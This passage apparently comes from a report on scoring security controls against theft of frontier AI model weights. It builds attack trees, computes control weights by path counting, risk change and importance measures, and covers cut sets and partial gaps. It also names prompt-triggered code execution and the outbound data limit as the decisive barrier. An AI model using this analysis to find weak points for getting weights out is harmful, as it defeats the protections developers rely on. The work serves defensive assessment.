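RAND's nine categories of attack vector make a good checklist because they draw on both sources. The example groups seven of them into four ways in. The four categories from ordinary computer security become remote intrusion, human intelligence becomes insider theft, supply chain attacks become a compromised supplier component, and unauthorised physical access becomes physical removal. The other two will go into the record of exclusions.

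An assessor could divide these much more finely. Kordy and colleagues write that division usually stops when a step is simple enough to understand and put a value on. Splitting two variants helps when they meet different controls, but it can do harm when they meet the same ones, because a rule that counts paths would then count those controls twice. Splitting the FedRAMP line on a checklist causes the same problem. The remedy is to keep variants together unless they meet different controls.

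The fourth step is to join the attacker's steps into paths. The assessor can work forwards from each entry point or backwards from the stolen copy. Working forwards is closer to how an intruder experiences the network, but it produces many branches that don't end in a theft. Working backwards means asking what the attacker must have had just before each step, so every branch ends in a theft and steps that several paths share show up early. In the example, all three network paths end with moving terabytes of data out of the data centre.

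The assessor also has to decide whether the order of steps matters. A plain AND is enough when the attacker only has to get past every control. A sequential AND is better if an alarm at an early step would give guards or engineers time to stop a later step, though it makes the calculations harder. The example uses plain AND nodes.

### Attaching controls: the seven-control example

The fifth step connects controls to attack steps. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) adds each countermeasure as a new node below the step it hinders. In the paper's example, physical access restrictions raise both the resources and the knowledge needed to break into a computer centre from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale. Attaching controls to individual steps shows when two controls do the same job, which can be hidden when they are attached to whole paths, though whole paths are quicker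 to use and easier for an outsider to check. This report's example is small enough to attach controls to whole paths.

| Control | A matching measure in RAND's benchmarks | Remote intrusion | Insider theft | Supplier component | Physical removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Staff login and device security | Multifactor authentication (SL1) | ✓ | | | |
| C2 Restricted access to model weights | Access only through software that makes copying harder (SL3) | ✓ | ✓ | | |
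| C3 Outbound data limit | Hardware limit on output rate (SL4) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| C4 Insider programme | Insider threat programme (SL3) | | ✓ | | |
| C5 Supplier checks | Review of supplier security (SL2) | | | ✓ | |
| C6 Guarding | Guarded data centre, authorised entry only (SL2) | | | | ✓ |
| C7 Encrypted storage | Keys held in a key management system (SL2) | | | | ✓ |

A tick means that an attacker on that path has to get past the control. The blank cells are judgements too:

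- The supplier component is already inside the serving system, which has to load the model weights in order to work. Restricting who else may use them (C2) doesn't get in its way.
- Encrypted storage protects a drive that somebody carries out of the building. It does little on the other paths, because the serving system decrypts the model weights to use them.
- A thief who carries out drives sends nothing over the network and never meets the outbound data limit.

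Each control also needs a *bypass probability*, the assumed chance that an attacker who meets the control gets past it. The example uses three values:

- 0.2 if the control is complete
- 0.5 if it is partial
- 1.0 if it is absent

These numbers are illustrative. Only the last has a firm basis, because an absent control can't stop anyone. The others would vary by control and by class of attacker, and a real assessment would need evidence for them. Unger and colleagues avoid the word "probability" and rate *feasibility* instead, because such ratings aren't statistical estimates. Their caution is sensible, but feasibility ratings are hard to combine along a path, so the example uses probabilities even though they look more precise than they are.

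### Merging shared steps

In the sixth step, the assessor looks for anything that appears more than once. C3 is on three paths and C2 is on two. If b1 means that the attacker gets past C1, and so on, the whole example fits on one line with each control appearing once:

Theft = [b3 AND (b5 OR (b2 AND (b1 OR b4)))] OR (b6 AND b7)

Merging shared controls changes the estimated risk. Suppose C1 to C5 are all partial, so each has a bypass probability of 0.5, and they fail independently. Remote intrusion and insider theft each have three controls, so each path has a 0.5³ = 0.125 chance of being open. The supplier path has two controls, so its chance is 0.25. If the assessor treats the three paths as independent, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − 0.125)² × (1 − 0.25), or 43 percent. With C2 and C3 counted once, it is 34 percent. The first figure is too high because it treats C3 as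 three independent controls, when C3 would close all three paths if it held.

Merging is right if whatever defeats the control on one path would also defeat it on the others. An outsider with a stolen account and a dishonest employee may both reach the model weights through the same interface, so one flaw in C2 could let both through. If the employee administers C2, the two cases have little in common and should stay separate. The example assumes that the two cases are alike.

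Larger models don't always reduce to a single line. In a strict tree each node has only one parent, so a shared step must be copied under each parent. Allowing several parents avoids the copies, but Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that working upwards from the bottom can then give wrong answers, as it did with the 43 percent. Counting a step twice doesn't affect some measures, such as the skill an attack requires, which is the highest skill needed for any of its steps. For probabilities and costs, the analyst needs a slower method, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of basic steps. Seven controls have only 128 combinations of holding and failing, so a spreadsheet can go through them all.

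### Recording exclusions

The last step is to write down what the model leaves out and why. Leaving a path out keeps the diagram short enough to review, and avoids inventing numbers for attacks that nobody on the team understands. But readers will take an unexplained omission as a judgement that the attack is impossible. For the example, the record would include these:

- The other four environments, which need their own trees.
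- AI-specific attacks. Some of these, such as training a new model to imitate the original's answers, take no copy of the model weights at all.
- Eavesdropping and side channels, which need specialist advice.
- Demands or operations by the developer's own government. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and warns that a developer whose own intelligence services operate at home has a much harder task.

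A step's absence from the ATT&CK catalogue is a poor reason to leave it out of the model. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense suggests drawing the tree first, then translating its steps into ATT&CK techniques and keeping any that match none, such as bribery.

### Generating the model automatically

Drawing attack paths by hand is slow, and researchers have tried for decades to automate it. Konsta and colleagues surveyed 20 papers and sorted the methods into three groups. Model-driven methods translate an existing description of the system into a tree or graph, but the description must already be close to a threat model. Analysis-driven methods, such as those of Sheyner and Ou, search a system for ways to reach a goal, and some become too slow on large systems. Vulnerability-driven methods fit templates of known attacks to the system, so they miss any attack that has no template. None of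 the 20 papers had a badge certifying that others could reproduce the results.

Konsta and colleagues add that the inputs can be a security risk, because a full network configuration is useful to an intruder. A finished map of the ways to steal a developer's model weights would be even more useful, so it needs protection too.

Large language models need less preparation. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, describe a system from Amazon Web Services that turns an application's source code into attack trees. ThreatForest works as follows:

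1. One AI agent reads the code and summarises the technology, data flows and login methods.
2. Another asks the user follow-up questions.
3. A third writes a list of threats, each naming an attacker, the access they have, what they do and what harm results.
4. For each threat, a further agent draws a tree with AND and OR nodes. These agents work in parallel.
5. A smaller language model matches each step to the ATT&CK technique with the most similar description, and another agent suggests mitigations.
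6. Ordinary code gives each step a probability of success and works out how likely an attacker is to reach each point in the tree.

The system stops at three points so that human experts can correct the summary, answer questions and review the threats. Simple programs also check each stage for structural faults, such as a reference to a component that doesn't exist.

Leo and colleagues ran it on seven sample applications, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. For comparison, they gave a single agent the same model and reading tools and asked for everything in one output. Three AI raters graded the results from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good. A fourth could only confirm or lower the grades. Matches to ATT&CK got a pass or fail.

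| Average over the sample applications | ThreatForest | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Different ATT&CK techniques | 89 | about 29 |
| Threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matches to ATT&CK | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time per application | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

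ThreatForest's main advantage is breadth, with nearly three times as many steps. Its weakness is matching those steps to ATT&CK techniques, where the raters accepted only 29 percent of the matches. An assessor who used those matches to look up borrowed control scores would often credit the wrong controls. The single agent named techniques from its own knowledge and did more than twice as well, so the errors come mainly from the smaller matching model. Newer language models may well do better still.

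AI raters assigned the grades, and human experts then reviewed them. A judge from a different family of models came within one grade of the panel on 97.6 percent of sampled items, so the grades aren't peculiar to one model. But the raters judged completeness by reading the trees. Nobody compared the trees with a known list of attack paths, and a rater can overlook the same path as the agent that drew the tree. Leo and colleagues also didn't check the probabilities against real attacks, and those probabilities depend partly on the unreliable ATT&CK matches.

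ThreatForest has two further problems when applied to model weights. Because it builds its trees in parallel, a stolen account that helps with two threats appears twice, and the assessor has to merge the duplicates. It also starts from source code, which contains nothing about guards, staff vetting or who delivers the servers. It could cheaply draft the remote intrusion branch and the digital part of insider theft, but someone would still have to draw the rest.

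### Missing paths

A missing path is the most serious error in the procedure. If the assessor had forgotten physical removal, C6 and C7 would lie on no path, and any rule that derives control weights from paths would give them zero weight. A developer with unguarded doors and unencrypted drives would get the same score as one with good guards and encryption. The other five controls would carry too much weight, and the developer would have a strong incentive to keep improving them.

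The example already has such a gap. RAND's AI-specific vectors include prompt-triggered code execution, in which text sent to the model causes the system around it to run the attacker's code. An attacker who managed this would start inside the serving system, like the compromised supplier component, but would not have to pass the supplier checks, so only C3 could stop the theft. The example omits this path and therefore understates how much depends on C3.

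An unnecessary path does less damage than a missing one. It gives some controls more weight than they deserve, and the developer may waste money on them. But a reviewer can see the path and challenge it, which isn't possible with a path that was left out. An assessor who is unsure about a path should therefore include it.

Schneier recommends having someone else add to the tree, repeatedly and perhaps over several months, and admits that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". A more systematic check is to match each of RAND's 38 vectors to a path or to a line in the record of exclusions. As with borrowed weights, any control left without a path stays "not scored" until somebody confirms that it does nothing against theft.

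Even a perfect check against the list would miss attacks that aren't on it. RAND assumes that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts, and says that from SL3 upwards a developer must expect attackers to have access or abilities it didn't foresee. The assessor can allow for this by adding a placeholder path that starts with the attacker already inside the serving system, by unknown means. The controls between that point and the outside world then receive weight.

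## Calculating control weights from the paths

Three rules can turn a set of attack paths into control weights. *Path counting* uses only the number of paths a control sits on. *Risk change* uses the increase in the chance of theft when the control is removed. *Best path* also removes one control at a time, but uses only the path most likely to succeed for the attacker. The table applies all three rules to the seven-control example, assuming every control is complete and so has a bypass probability of 0.2.

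| Control | Path counting: weight | Risk change: added risk | Risk change: weight | Best path: added risk | Best path: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Staff login and device security | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 Restricted access to model weights | 0.20 | 0.044 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| C3 Outbound data limit | 0.30 | 0.198 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| C4 Insider programme | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
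| C5 Supplier checks | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| C6 Guarding | 0.10 | 0.152 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| C7 Encrypted storage | 0.10 | 0.152 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

(The risk-change weights add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

C3 ranks first or joint first under every rule. The rules differ most on C2, which ranks second under path counting but gets 6 percent of the score under risk change and none under best path.

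### Path counting

The formula is:

w_i = n_i / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_7)

Here w_i is the control weight of control i, and n_i is the number of attack paths on which the attacker has to get past that control. Remote intrusion and insider theft have three controls each, and the supplier and physical paths have two each, so the n_i values sum to 10. C3 is on three paths, so its weight is 3/10.

The main attraction of counting paths is that it requires no probability estimates. Idika and Bhargava, in *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application*, consider these probabilities infeasible to obtain in practice. They also object to doing arithmetic with difficulty ratings, since a flaw rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as hard to exploit as one rated 2. But they concede that a count of paths ignores the attacker's effort. A network with 20 very hard attack paths may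 be safer than one with a single easy path.

Control weights have the same problem. C1 and C6 each get 0.10 because each is on one path. But an attacker who gets past the staff login still faces restricted access and the outbound data limit, while a thief who gets past the guards faces only the encryption. A simple correction is to give each path one point and divide it among the path's controls. C5, C6 and C7 then get 0.125 each, and C1 and C4 drop to 0.08.

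Splitting paths needlessly also distorts the weights. If remote intrusion is split into two variants that meet the same three controls, the sum rises to 13 and the weight for guarding falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

### Change in overall risk

Risk change needs two formulas:

added risk_i = Q(b_i = 1) − Q

w_i = added risk_i / (sum of the added risks of all seven controls)

Q is the probability that at least one path is open to the attacker, and b_i is the probability that the attacker bypasses control i. Q(b_i = 1) is the value of Q with control i absent and the others unchanged.

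Because the paths share controls, the assessor calculates Q from the merged formula, in which each control appears once. If the controls fail independently, the probability of an AND is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and the probability of an OR is 1 minus the chance that none of its options succeeds.

1. The attacker gets past C1 or C4: 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.
2. And past C2: 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072.
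3. Or, instead of all that, past C5: 1 − (1 − 0.072) × 0.8 = 0.2576.
4. And past C3, which completes a theft over the network: 0.2576 × 0.2 = 0.0515.
5. Physical removal needs C6 and C7: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
6. Either kind of theft: Q = 1 − (1 − 0.0515) × (1 − 0.04) = 0.089.

To remove C3, the assessor repeats the steps with b3 = 1. Step 4 then gives 0.2576, and Q rises by 0.198 to 0.287. The same calculation applies to each of the other six controls.

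Removing C2 adds less than a third as much risk as removing C6, even though C2 is on twice as many paths. Removing a complete control makes each path it is on five times as likely to be open. This raises the probability from 0.008 to 0.04 for a path with three controls and from 0.04 to 0.2 for a path with two, an increase five times as large. A control on a few short paths can therefore matter more than one on many longer paths.

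Larger models need a computer. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, which tests one attack step at a time and merges branches that have the same remaining tests. The diagram is usually compact, and a program visits each point in it once. The program can also handle separately any part of the model that shares nothing with the rest, such as physical removal in the example.

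The alternative is to simulate many attacks and count the successes. Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel (2021) did this in *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* for a small company network where attackers can reach a database server from the web server or from staff workstations. For each condition, they ran one simulation with it true and one with it false, then took the difference in the attacker's chance of success. A flaw in the database software, which every route needs, scored 0.778. Permission for workstations to connect to the database scored 0.353, about 15 times the score of 0.023 for the web server's permission, although the two permissions look alike on a network diagram.

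Sampling error in a simulation can obscure small differences. The standard error of the estimate of C1's added risk (0.020) would be about 0.013 with 1,000 simulated attacks per run and about 0.0013 with 100,000.

### The attacker's best path

Best path replaces Q with R:

R = the highest value, over all paths, of the product of b_i for the controls on that path

Each control's weight is R(b_i = 1) − R, as before. In the example, the remote intrusion and insider theft paths each have a product of 0.008, and the supplier and physical paths each have a product of 0.04, so R, the largest product, is 0.04. Removing C3, C5, C6 or C7 leaves one of the short paths with a single obstacle and raises R to 0.2. Removing C2 raises the products of the two long paths only to 0.04, so R does not change.

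Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, use this formula to judge defence plans written by language models. Their introductory example has four controls and a budget for two. The controls cut the attacker's chance of success on the steps they cover by 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The best pair leaves out the strongest control and includes one of the weakest, which guards the direct route to the target.

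The formula is also quick to compute. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so finding the attacker's best path becomes a shortest-path problem. Malacaria and Zhang report that a solver built on this idea can typically find the best set of controls for a graph of 20,000 nodes in under four minutes.

*How hard can it be?* (2024) applies the same measure to attack trees and treats it as a worst case, because the attacker knows every probability and picks the best option. A persistent attacker could do better, though. Q (0.089) is higher than R (0.04) because an attacker who fails on one path may try another.

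Q is also a simplification, because it assumes that the attacker can try every path but that each control has only one chance to fail. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models attackers who can abandon a half-finished path, attack elsewhere and come back. Calculating their exact chances of success is weakly NP-hard, even in simple networks with at most two attempts per control, so no known method is fast in every case.

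The zeros are the main objection to using best path for a score. A developer could drop either C1 or C2 without losing points, but dropping both leaves remote intrusion with only one obstacle and raises R to 0.2. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), similarly warned the US nuclear regulator that individual components can look insignificant even when the group they belong to is significant. Risk change also understates such groups, but it is the better default for a score because it gives every control on a path some weight. Best path is more useful for checking which path a single determined attempt would probably take.

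### Importance measures from reliability engineering

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defines measures for ranking nuclear safety features. Engineers calculate these measures from fault trees, which have the same AND and OR nodes as attack trees but end in an accident. A component failure in a fault tree corresponds to an attacker getting past a control.

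Three of the measures bear directly on control weights. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, give their formulas, which look like this in the notation of the example:

| Measure | Formula | C3 | C6, C7 | C5 | C2 | C1, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Q(b_i = 1) − Q(b_i = 0) | 0.247 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| Risk achievement worth | Q(b_i = 1) / Q | 3.21 | 2.70 | 2.59 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
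| Fussell-Vesely importance | P(at least one path through control i is open) / Q | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

A control's *Birnbaum importance* is the probability that the theft succeeds if the control always fails, minus the probability that it succeeds if the control never fails. This equals the probability that the control decides whether the theft succeeds. It is the same quantity as Matthews and colleagues' difference between "true" and "false". According to Kordy and colleagues, Roy, Kim and Trivedi had used it earlier to rank defences in their 2010 attack countermeasure trees.

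*Risk achievement worth* is the factor by which risk grows when the control is absent. Without the outbound data limit, theft is 3.2 times as likely. *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the probability that at least one path through the control was open, given that the attacker succeeded. For C3, it is 58 percent.

Risk change is closely related to the first two:

added risk_i = (1 − b_i) × Birnbaum importance_i = (risk achievement worth_i − 1) × Q

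All seven controls in the example have the same b_i, so normalising the Birnbaum figures gives exactly the risk-change weights. An assessor who starts from risk achievement worth has to subtract 1 from each figure before normalising, because a useless control has a worth of 1. Without the subtraction, a useless control would receive part of the score, and C1 would get 0.08 instead of 0.03.

The measures give different weights when some controls are missing. If a developer has no outbound data limit, removing it adds no risk, so the risk-change rule, applied to the developer's current controls, gives its biggest gap a weight of zero. Birnbaum importance stays at 0.247 because it doesn't depend on the control's own bypass probability. This is an advantage for control weights, since a developer can't shrink a control's weight by neglecting it, although Haugen and Rausand note that people may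 regard it as a weakness of the measure. An assessor can either calculate added risk from a baseline in which every control is complete, or use Birnbaum importance. The weights below use normalised Birnbaum importance for developers with gaps and for controls with unequal bypass probabilities.

Birnbaum importance can also be calculated without probabilities. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) distinguishes reliability importance from *structural importance*, which needs only the layout. To calculate a control's structural importance, the assessor goes through the 64 combinations in which the other six controls hold or fail, and counts those in which that control decides the outcome. C3 decides 33 of them (a normalised weight of 0.31), C6 and C7 decide 21 each (0.20 each), C5 decides 15 (0.14), C2 decides nine (0.09), and C1 and C4 decide three each (0.03 each).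 The ranking is the same as under risk change. If an assessor wants to avoid probabilities, structural importance is a better choice than path counting.

Assessors who do use probabilities can't gather good evidence for all of them. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, calculating Birnbaum importance, and then spending most of their effort on the inputs that rank highest. In the example, that means finding out how well the outbound data limit works before commissioning a study of the insider programme.

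The importance values calculated for each control are more informative than a division into "critical" and "non-critical" controls. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes one scheme that calls a component highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. A component also qualifies if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 100. By that test, every control in the example except C1 and C4 is highly significant. Other schemes use different cutoffs, and the committee says that nobody knows how these choices relate to the actual risk of an accident.

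### Cut sets

A *cut set* is a set of controls that blocks every attack path if all of them hold. (Fault-tree analysts use "minimal cut set" for nearly the opposite, a set of failures that together cause the accident. Their minimal cut sets correspond to attack paths here.) A cut set is minimal if it stops working when the assessor takes any one control out. The example has six:

- C3 with either C6 or C7
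- C2 and C5 with either C6 or C7
- C1, C4 and C5 with either C6 or C7

*Minimum-cut hardening* means finding the smallest or cheapest cut set and putting resources into its controls first. In the example, the smallest cut sets pair the outbound data limit with either guarding or encryption. If the data limit were very expensive, restricted access and supplier checks could replace it.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to favour small cut sets. It analyses a game called Cut-The-Rope, in which a defender guards points on a graph while an attacker advances towards a target. The defender's best strategy is to guard a smallest cut. If the defender checks only one path, the best place to check is the point nearest the target, because a check at an earlier point would miss an intruder who had already passed it.

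*Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. It ranks fixes by how much each reduces expected impact, and on one well-studied graph it favours stopping the attack a step earlier than a previous analysis did. Its impact measure includes harm that builds up during the attack. In weight theft, nearly all the harm comes at the end, when the weights are lost, so the argument for early controls is weaker.

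A cut set stops all theft only if every control in it works. Suppose the developer completes C3 and C6 and leaves out the other five. Every path then has one complete control on it, but each of those controls fails one time in five, so the chance of theft is 36 percent. Completing all seven lowers it to 9 percent. Larger cut sets do worse on their own because more controls have to work. C2, C5 and C6 leave a 49 percent chance of theft, and C1, C4, C5 and C6 leave 59 percent.

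A cut set is also only guaranteed to block the paths that were listed. *Methods for Path Set Attribute Calculation in Network Systems* (2026) gives an example in which removing two links breaks all three listed paths but leaves a fourth, unlisted one open. In the seven-control example, a developer who relied on C2, C5 and C6 would have no control blocking the omitted path, prompt-triggered code execution.

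Cut sets are a poor basis for control weights. C5 appears in four of the six and C3 in only two, because there are more ways to manage without C3. Cut sets are better suited to a separate requirement, such as that every developer have at least one cut set fully in place. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, some nuclear operators similarly decide what is important from the combinations of equipment that prevent an accident, without using importance measures. The committee agrees that this may help to provide several layers of defence.

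Finding the smallest cut set is easy when each control guards exactly one link in a graph, but much harder when one control covers many links, as C3 does. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) reviews research on choosing defences for attack graphs and describes these problems as often intractable.

### Betweenness centrality as a rough substitute

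When exact methods are too slow, analysts can use *betweenness centrality*, which measures how often a point lies on the shortest routes between other points:

B(v) = sum, over all pairs s and t, of σ_st(v) / σ_st

Here v is the point being scored, s and t are two other points, σ_st is the number of shortest routes between them, and σ_st(v) is the number of those routes that pass through v. For theft paths, it makes sense to let s be the attacker's starting point and t the stolen copy. If each control counts as one step, the shortest routes in the example are the supplier path and the physical path. C3, C5, C6 and C7 each lie on one of these two paths and score 0.5, and the other controls score zero. These scores are another form of the best-path weights and have the same unhelpful zeros.

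How good a substitute centrality is depends on the network. *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (2026) used centrality to place security monitors on 30 random graphs with 10 to 20 points each. Betweenness did best of the three measures tested, but choosing the best result from all three did better on average. The study recommends that approach if a gap of 10 percent from the optimal placement is acceptable. Betweenness alone took a third of the time or less. Random graphs of that size are an easier test than real networks, which have deliberate bottlenecks and isolated zones.

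Different centrality measures can also disagree. *VIVID* (2025) used them to decide which program files to repair first. In one test application, betweenness ranked one file first and every other measure ranked another first. Betweenness is reasonable for a first look at a scanned network of thousands of machines, but it ignores how strong each control is, so it is hard to justify as the basis of a score when Q can be calculated.

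### How control weights shift with the attacker

The weights in the opening table apply only to OC4. They can differ for another class of attacker, which may have different paths available and different probabilities of bypassing the controls.

The weights change for a weaker attacker who can attempt only remote intrusion. For example, RAND rates bribery as unlikely to succeed at OC2, so an assessor might drop the insider path for that class. If the assessor also drops the supplier and physical paths, only C1, C2 and C3 matter. Removing any one of them raises the chance of theft from 0.008 to 0.04, so each has a weight of 0.33. Staff login security rises from 3 percent of the score to a third. For a dishonest employee acting alone, C2, C3 and C4 would each have a third.

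In *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs*, Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019) similarly criticize methods that rely on standard severity scores for software flaws. Those scores are quick to use but, unlike attack graphs, can't distinguish insiders from outsiders.

A stronger attacker can reduce the weight of the control it bypasses more easily. Suppose a state group is good at compromising suppliers, so that even complete supplier checks (C5) have a bypass probability of 0.5. The weight of C5 then falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and the weight of C3 rises from 0.27 to 0.46, because the group gets past C5 more often and C3 is the only other control on the supplier path.

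Most developers face several kinds of attacker. *An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2020) lets the analyst either fix one of six attacker profiles or give each profile a probability and draw one at random at the start of each simulated attack. Profiles can differ in behaviour as well as ability. For example, *Quantitative Security Risk Modeling and Analysis with RisQFLan* (2021) includes an attacker that tries attacks at random until one works.

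An assessor who mixes attacker profiles should average the added risks before normalising them. If half the attackers are remote-only and half are OC4, this gives C1 a weight of 0.06. Averaging the two normalised weights, 0.33 and 0.03, would give 0.18, which is too high because the remote-only attackers rarely succeed. For a security level, using one fixed attacker class is simpler, since RAND defines each level by the class it should thwart.

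### How control weights depend on the other controls

The rest of the developer's defences matter as much as the attacker. Two cases show how large the effect can be:

| Control | All complete | C7 absent | C5 absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Staff login and device security | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C2 Restricted access to model weights | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| C3 Outbound data limit | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
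| C4 Insider programme | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C5 Supplier checks | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| C6 Guarding | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| C7 Encrypted storage | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Without encryption, anybody who gets a drive past the guards has a usable copy, so guarding carries 60 percent of the weight. Without supplier checks, C1, C2 and C4 carry no weight, because an attacker can always start inside the serving system, and in this model it then makes no difference whether the login and access controls hold.

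Rankings can reverse even when the layout stays the same. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) considers a system that works as long as two of its three parts work. The most reliable part has the highest Birnbaum importance if every part works less than half the time, but the least reliable part does if every part works more than half the time.

### Fixed control weights or recalculation

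An assessor therefore has to decide whether to use the same control weights for everyone or to recalculate them for each developer.

The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* gives fixed weights to the requirements the US government uses to score how well defence contractors protect sensitive information. At Level 2, a contractor loses five points for an unmet requirement if the gap could lead to serious exploitation of the network or loss of the information, three if the effect is specific and confined, and one if it is limited or indirect. At Level 3, every requirement is worth one point, because a contractor needs a full Level 2 score before it can apply.

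With fixed weights, a developer knows in advance how much each gap will lower its score, and outsiders can compare two scores. But fixed weights go out of date. For example, the US Department of Defense (DoD) plans a new scoring method for when it adopts the next revision of the underlying NIST requirements.

The larger problem is that fixed weights are accurate only near the baseline used to calculate them. Suppose one developer lacks C6 and C7, and another lacks C3 and C6. The first has no controls on its physical path, so its chance of theft in the model is 100 percent, compared with 41 percent for the second. Yet with the risk-change weights, the first loses 0.42 and the second loses 0.48, so the first looks safer. The Level 3 rule for contractors avoids some of this problem by requiring the baseline before it scores anything else.

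Recalculation gives correct results for both developers, and it needn't be slow. Stan and colleagues write the risk as an equation that includes the possible countermeasures, so they can test a new combination without regenerating the attack graph. The merged formula for the example also makes this possible.

But recalculating the weights rewards neglect. If a developer skips supplier checks, the weights of C1, C2 and C4 fall to zero, and the developer can then abandon those three controls without lowering its score. The zero weights are accurate, since the modeled chance of theft is 23 percent either way, but they would create a terrible incentive, and the developer would have four gaps to close instead of one. Recalculated scores are also hard to compare, because the same gap lowers different developers' scores by different amounts.

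Control weights should reflect a developer's layout but not its gaps. A developer that keeps no model weights in its own buildings has different theft paths, so its control weights should differ too. Failing to hire guards is a gap and shouldn't change the control weights. The assessor can therefore draw the paths for the developer's actual layout, calculate the control weights as if every control were complete, and leave them fixed until the layout or the attacker class changes.

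Recalculation is still useful for deciding what to fix next, because the order of fixes depends on current gaps. For such decisions, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards prefers direct estimates of accident risk, and sees importance measures as a substitute when those estimates are hard to make. An assessor who can calculate Q for a particular developer can compare Q before and after each possible fix, without using control weights.

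## Scoring attackers who combine several partial gaps

A control's weight measures the loss from a gap in that control alone, assuming every other control is complete. Most developers have several gaps, many of them partial. A weighted sum adds the losses as if the gaps were independent, so the score is badly wrong when two of them lie on the same attack path.

Suppose Developer X has incomplete guarding (C6) and incomplete encryption of stored model weights (C7), both on the physical removal path. Developer Y has incomplete guarding and incomplete supplier checks (C5), which lie on different paths. Path counting gives each of these controls a weight of 0.10. If a partial control earns half credit, each developer loses 0.05 twice and scores 90 percent.

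Their chances of theft are far apart. A partial control has a bypass probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2, so the merged formula gives these results:

| Partial controls | Theft over the network | Physical removal | Chance of theft | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.089 | |
| C5 only | 0.107 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.143 | 0.053 |
| C6 only, or C7 only | 0.052 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.057 |
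| C6 and C7 (Developer X) | 0.052 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.289 | 0.199 |
| C5 and C6 (Developer Y) | 0.107 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.196 | 0.107 |

The chance of theft in each row is 1 − (1 − network) × (1 − physical). With C5 partial, the value in the network column is 0.2 × [1 − (1 − 0.072) × 0.5] = 0.107. Added risks are calculated from unrounded figures.

The three gaps are almost equally serious on their own. Developer X's two gaps together add 0.199, more than the 0.114 sum of their separate effects. Each makes the physical path 2.5 times as likely to be open, so together they make it 6.25 times as likely. Developer Y's gaps together add slightly less than the 0.110 sum of their separate effects, because an attacker who could succeed by both routes needs only one.

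Better control weights do not solve the problem. With the risk-change weights, Developer X scores 79 percent and Developer Y 80 percent. The error comes from adding up weighted scores, so it will occur with any set of fixed weights.

### Turning "partly implemented" into a probability

The calculation needs a bypass probability for every partial control, which is the hardest input to justify and can't be derived from half credit. If the bypass probability is 0.2 for a complete control, 0.5 for a partial one and 1.0 for an absent one, a lone partial control adds 37.5 percent as much risk as an absent one. Half credit implies 50 percent, so it is a little harsh on single gaps, but it is much too lenient on Developer X's pair.

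The choice of number matters more for X than for Y:

| Bypass probability of a partial control | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.137 | 0.126 |
| 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 | 0.659 | 0.297 |

Developer X is worse off in every row, so an assessor can be fairly confident about the ranking without being confident about the size of the difference.

Part of the difficulty is that "partial" can mean two things. A control has *partial strength* if it is in place everywhere but works less well than it should, and *partial coverage* if it works properly on some systems but is missing from others. Suppose a data centre has four doors. If all four have poorly trained guards, the guarding has partial strength, and every intruder faces the same weak obstacle. If three have good guards and the fourth has none, the guarding has partial coverage, and an intruder who has watched the building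 will use the fourth door.

If an intruder can choose which door to use, the bypass probability is 1, the same as having no guards at all. Averaging over the doors gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4, which would be right for an intruder who picked a door at random. With every other control complete, the chance of theft is 0.241 when the intruder can choose, compared with 0.127 under the averaged figure.

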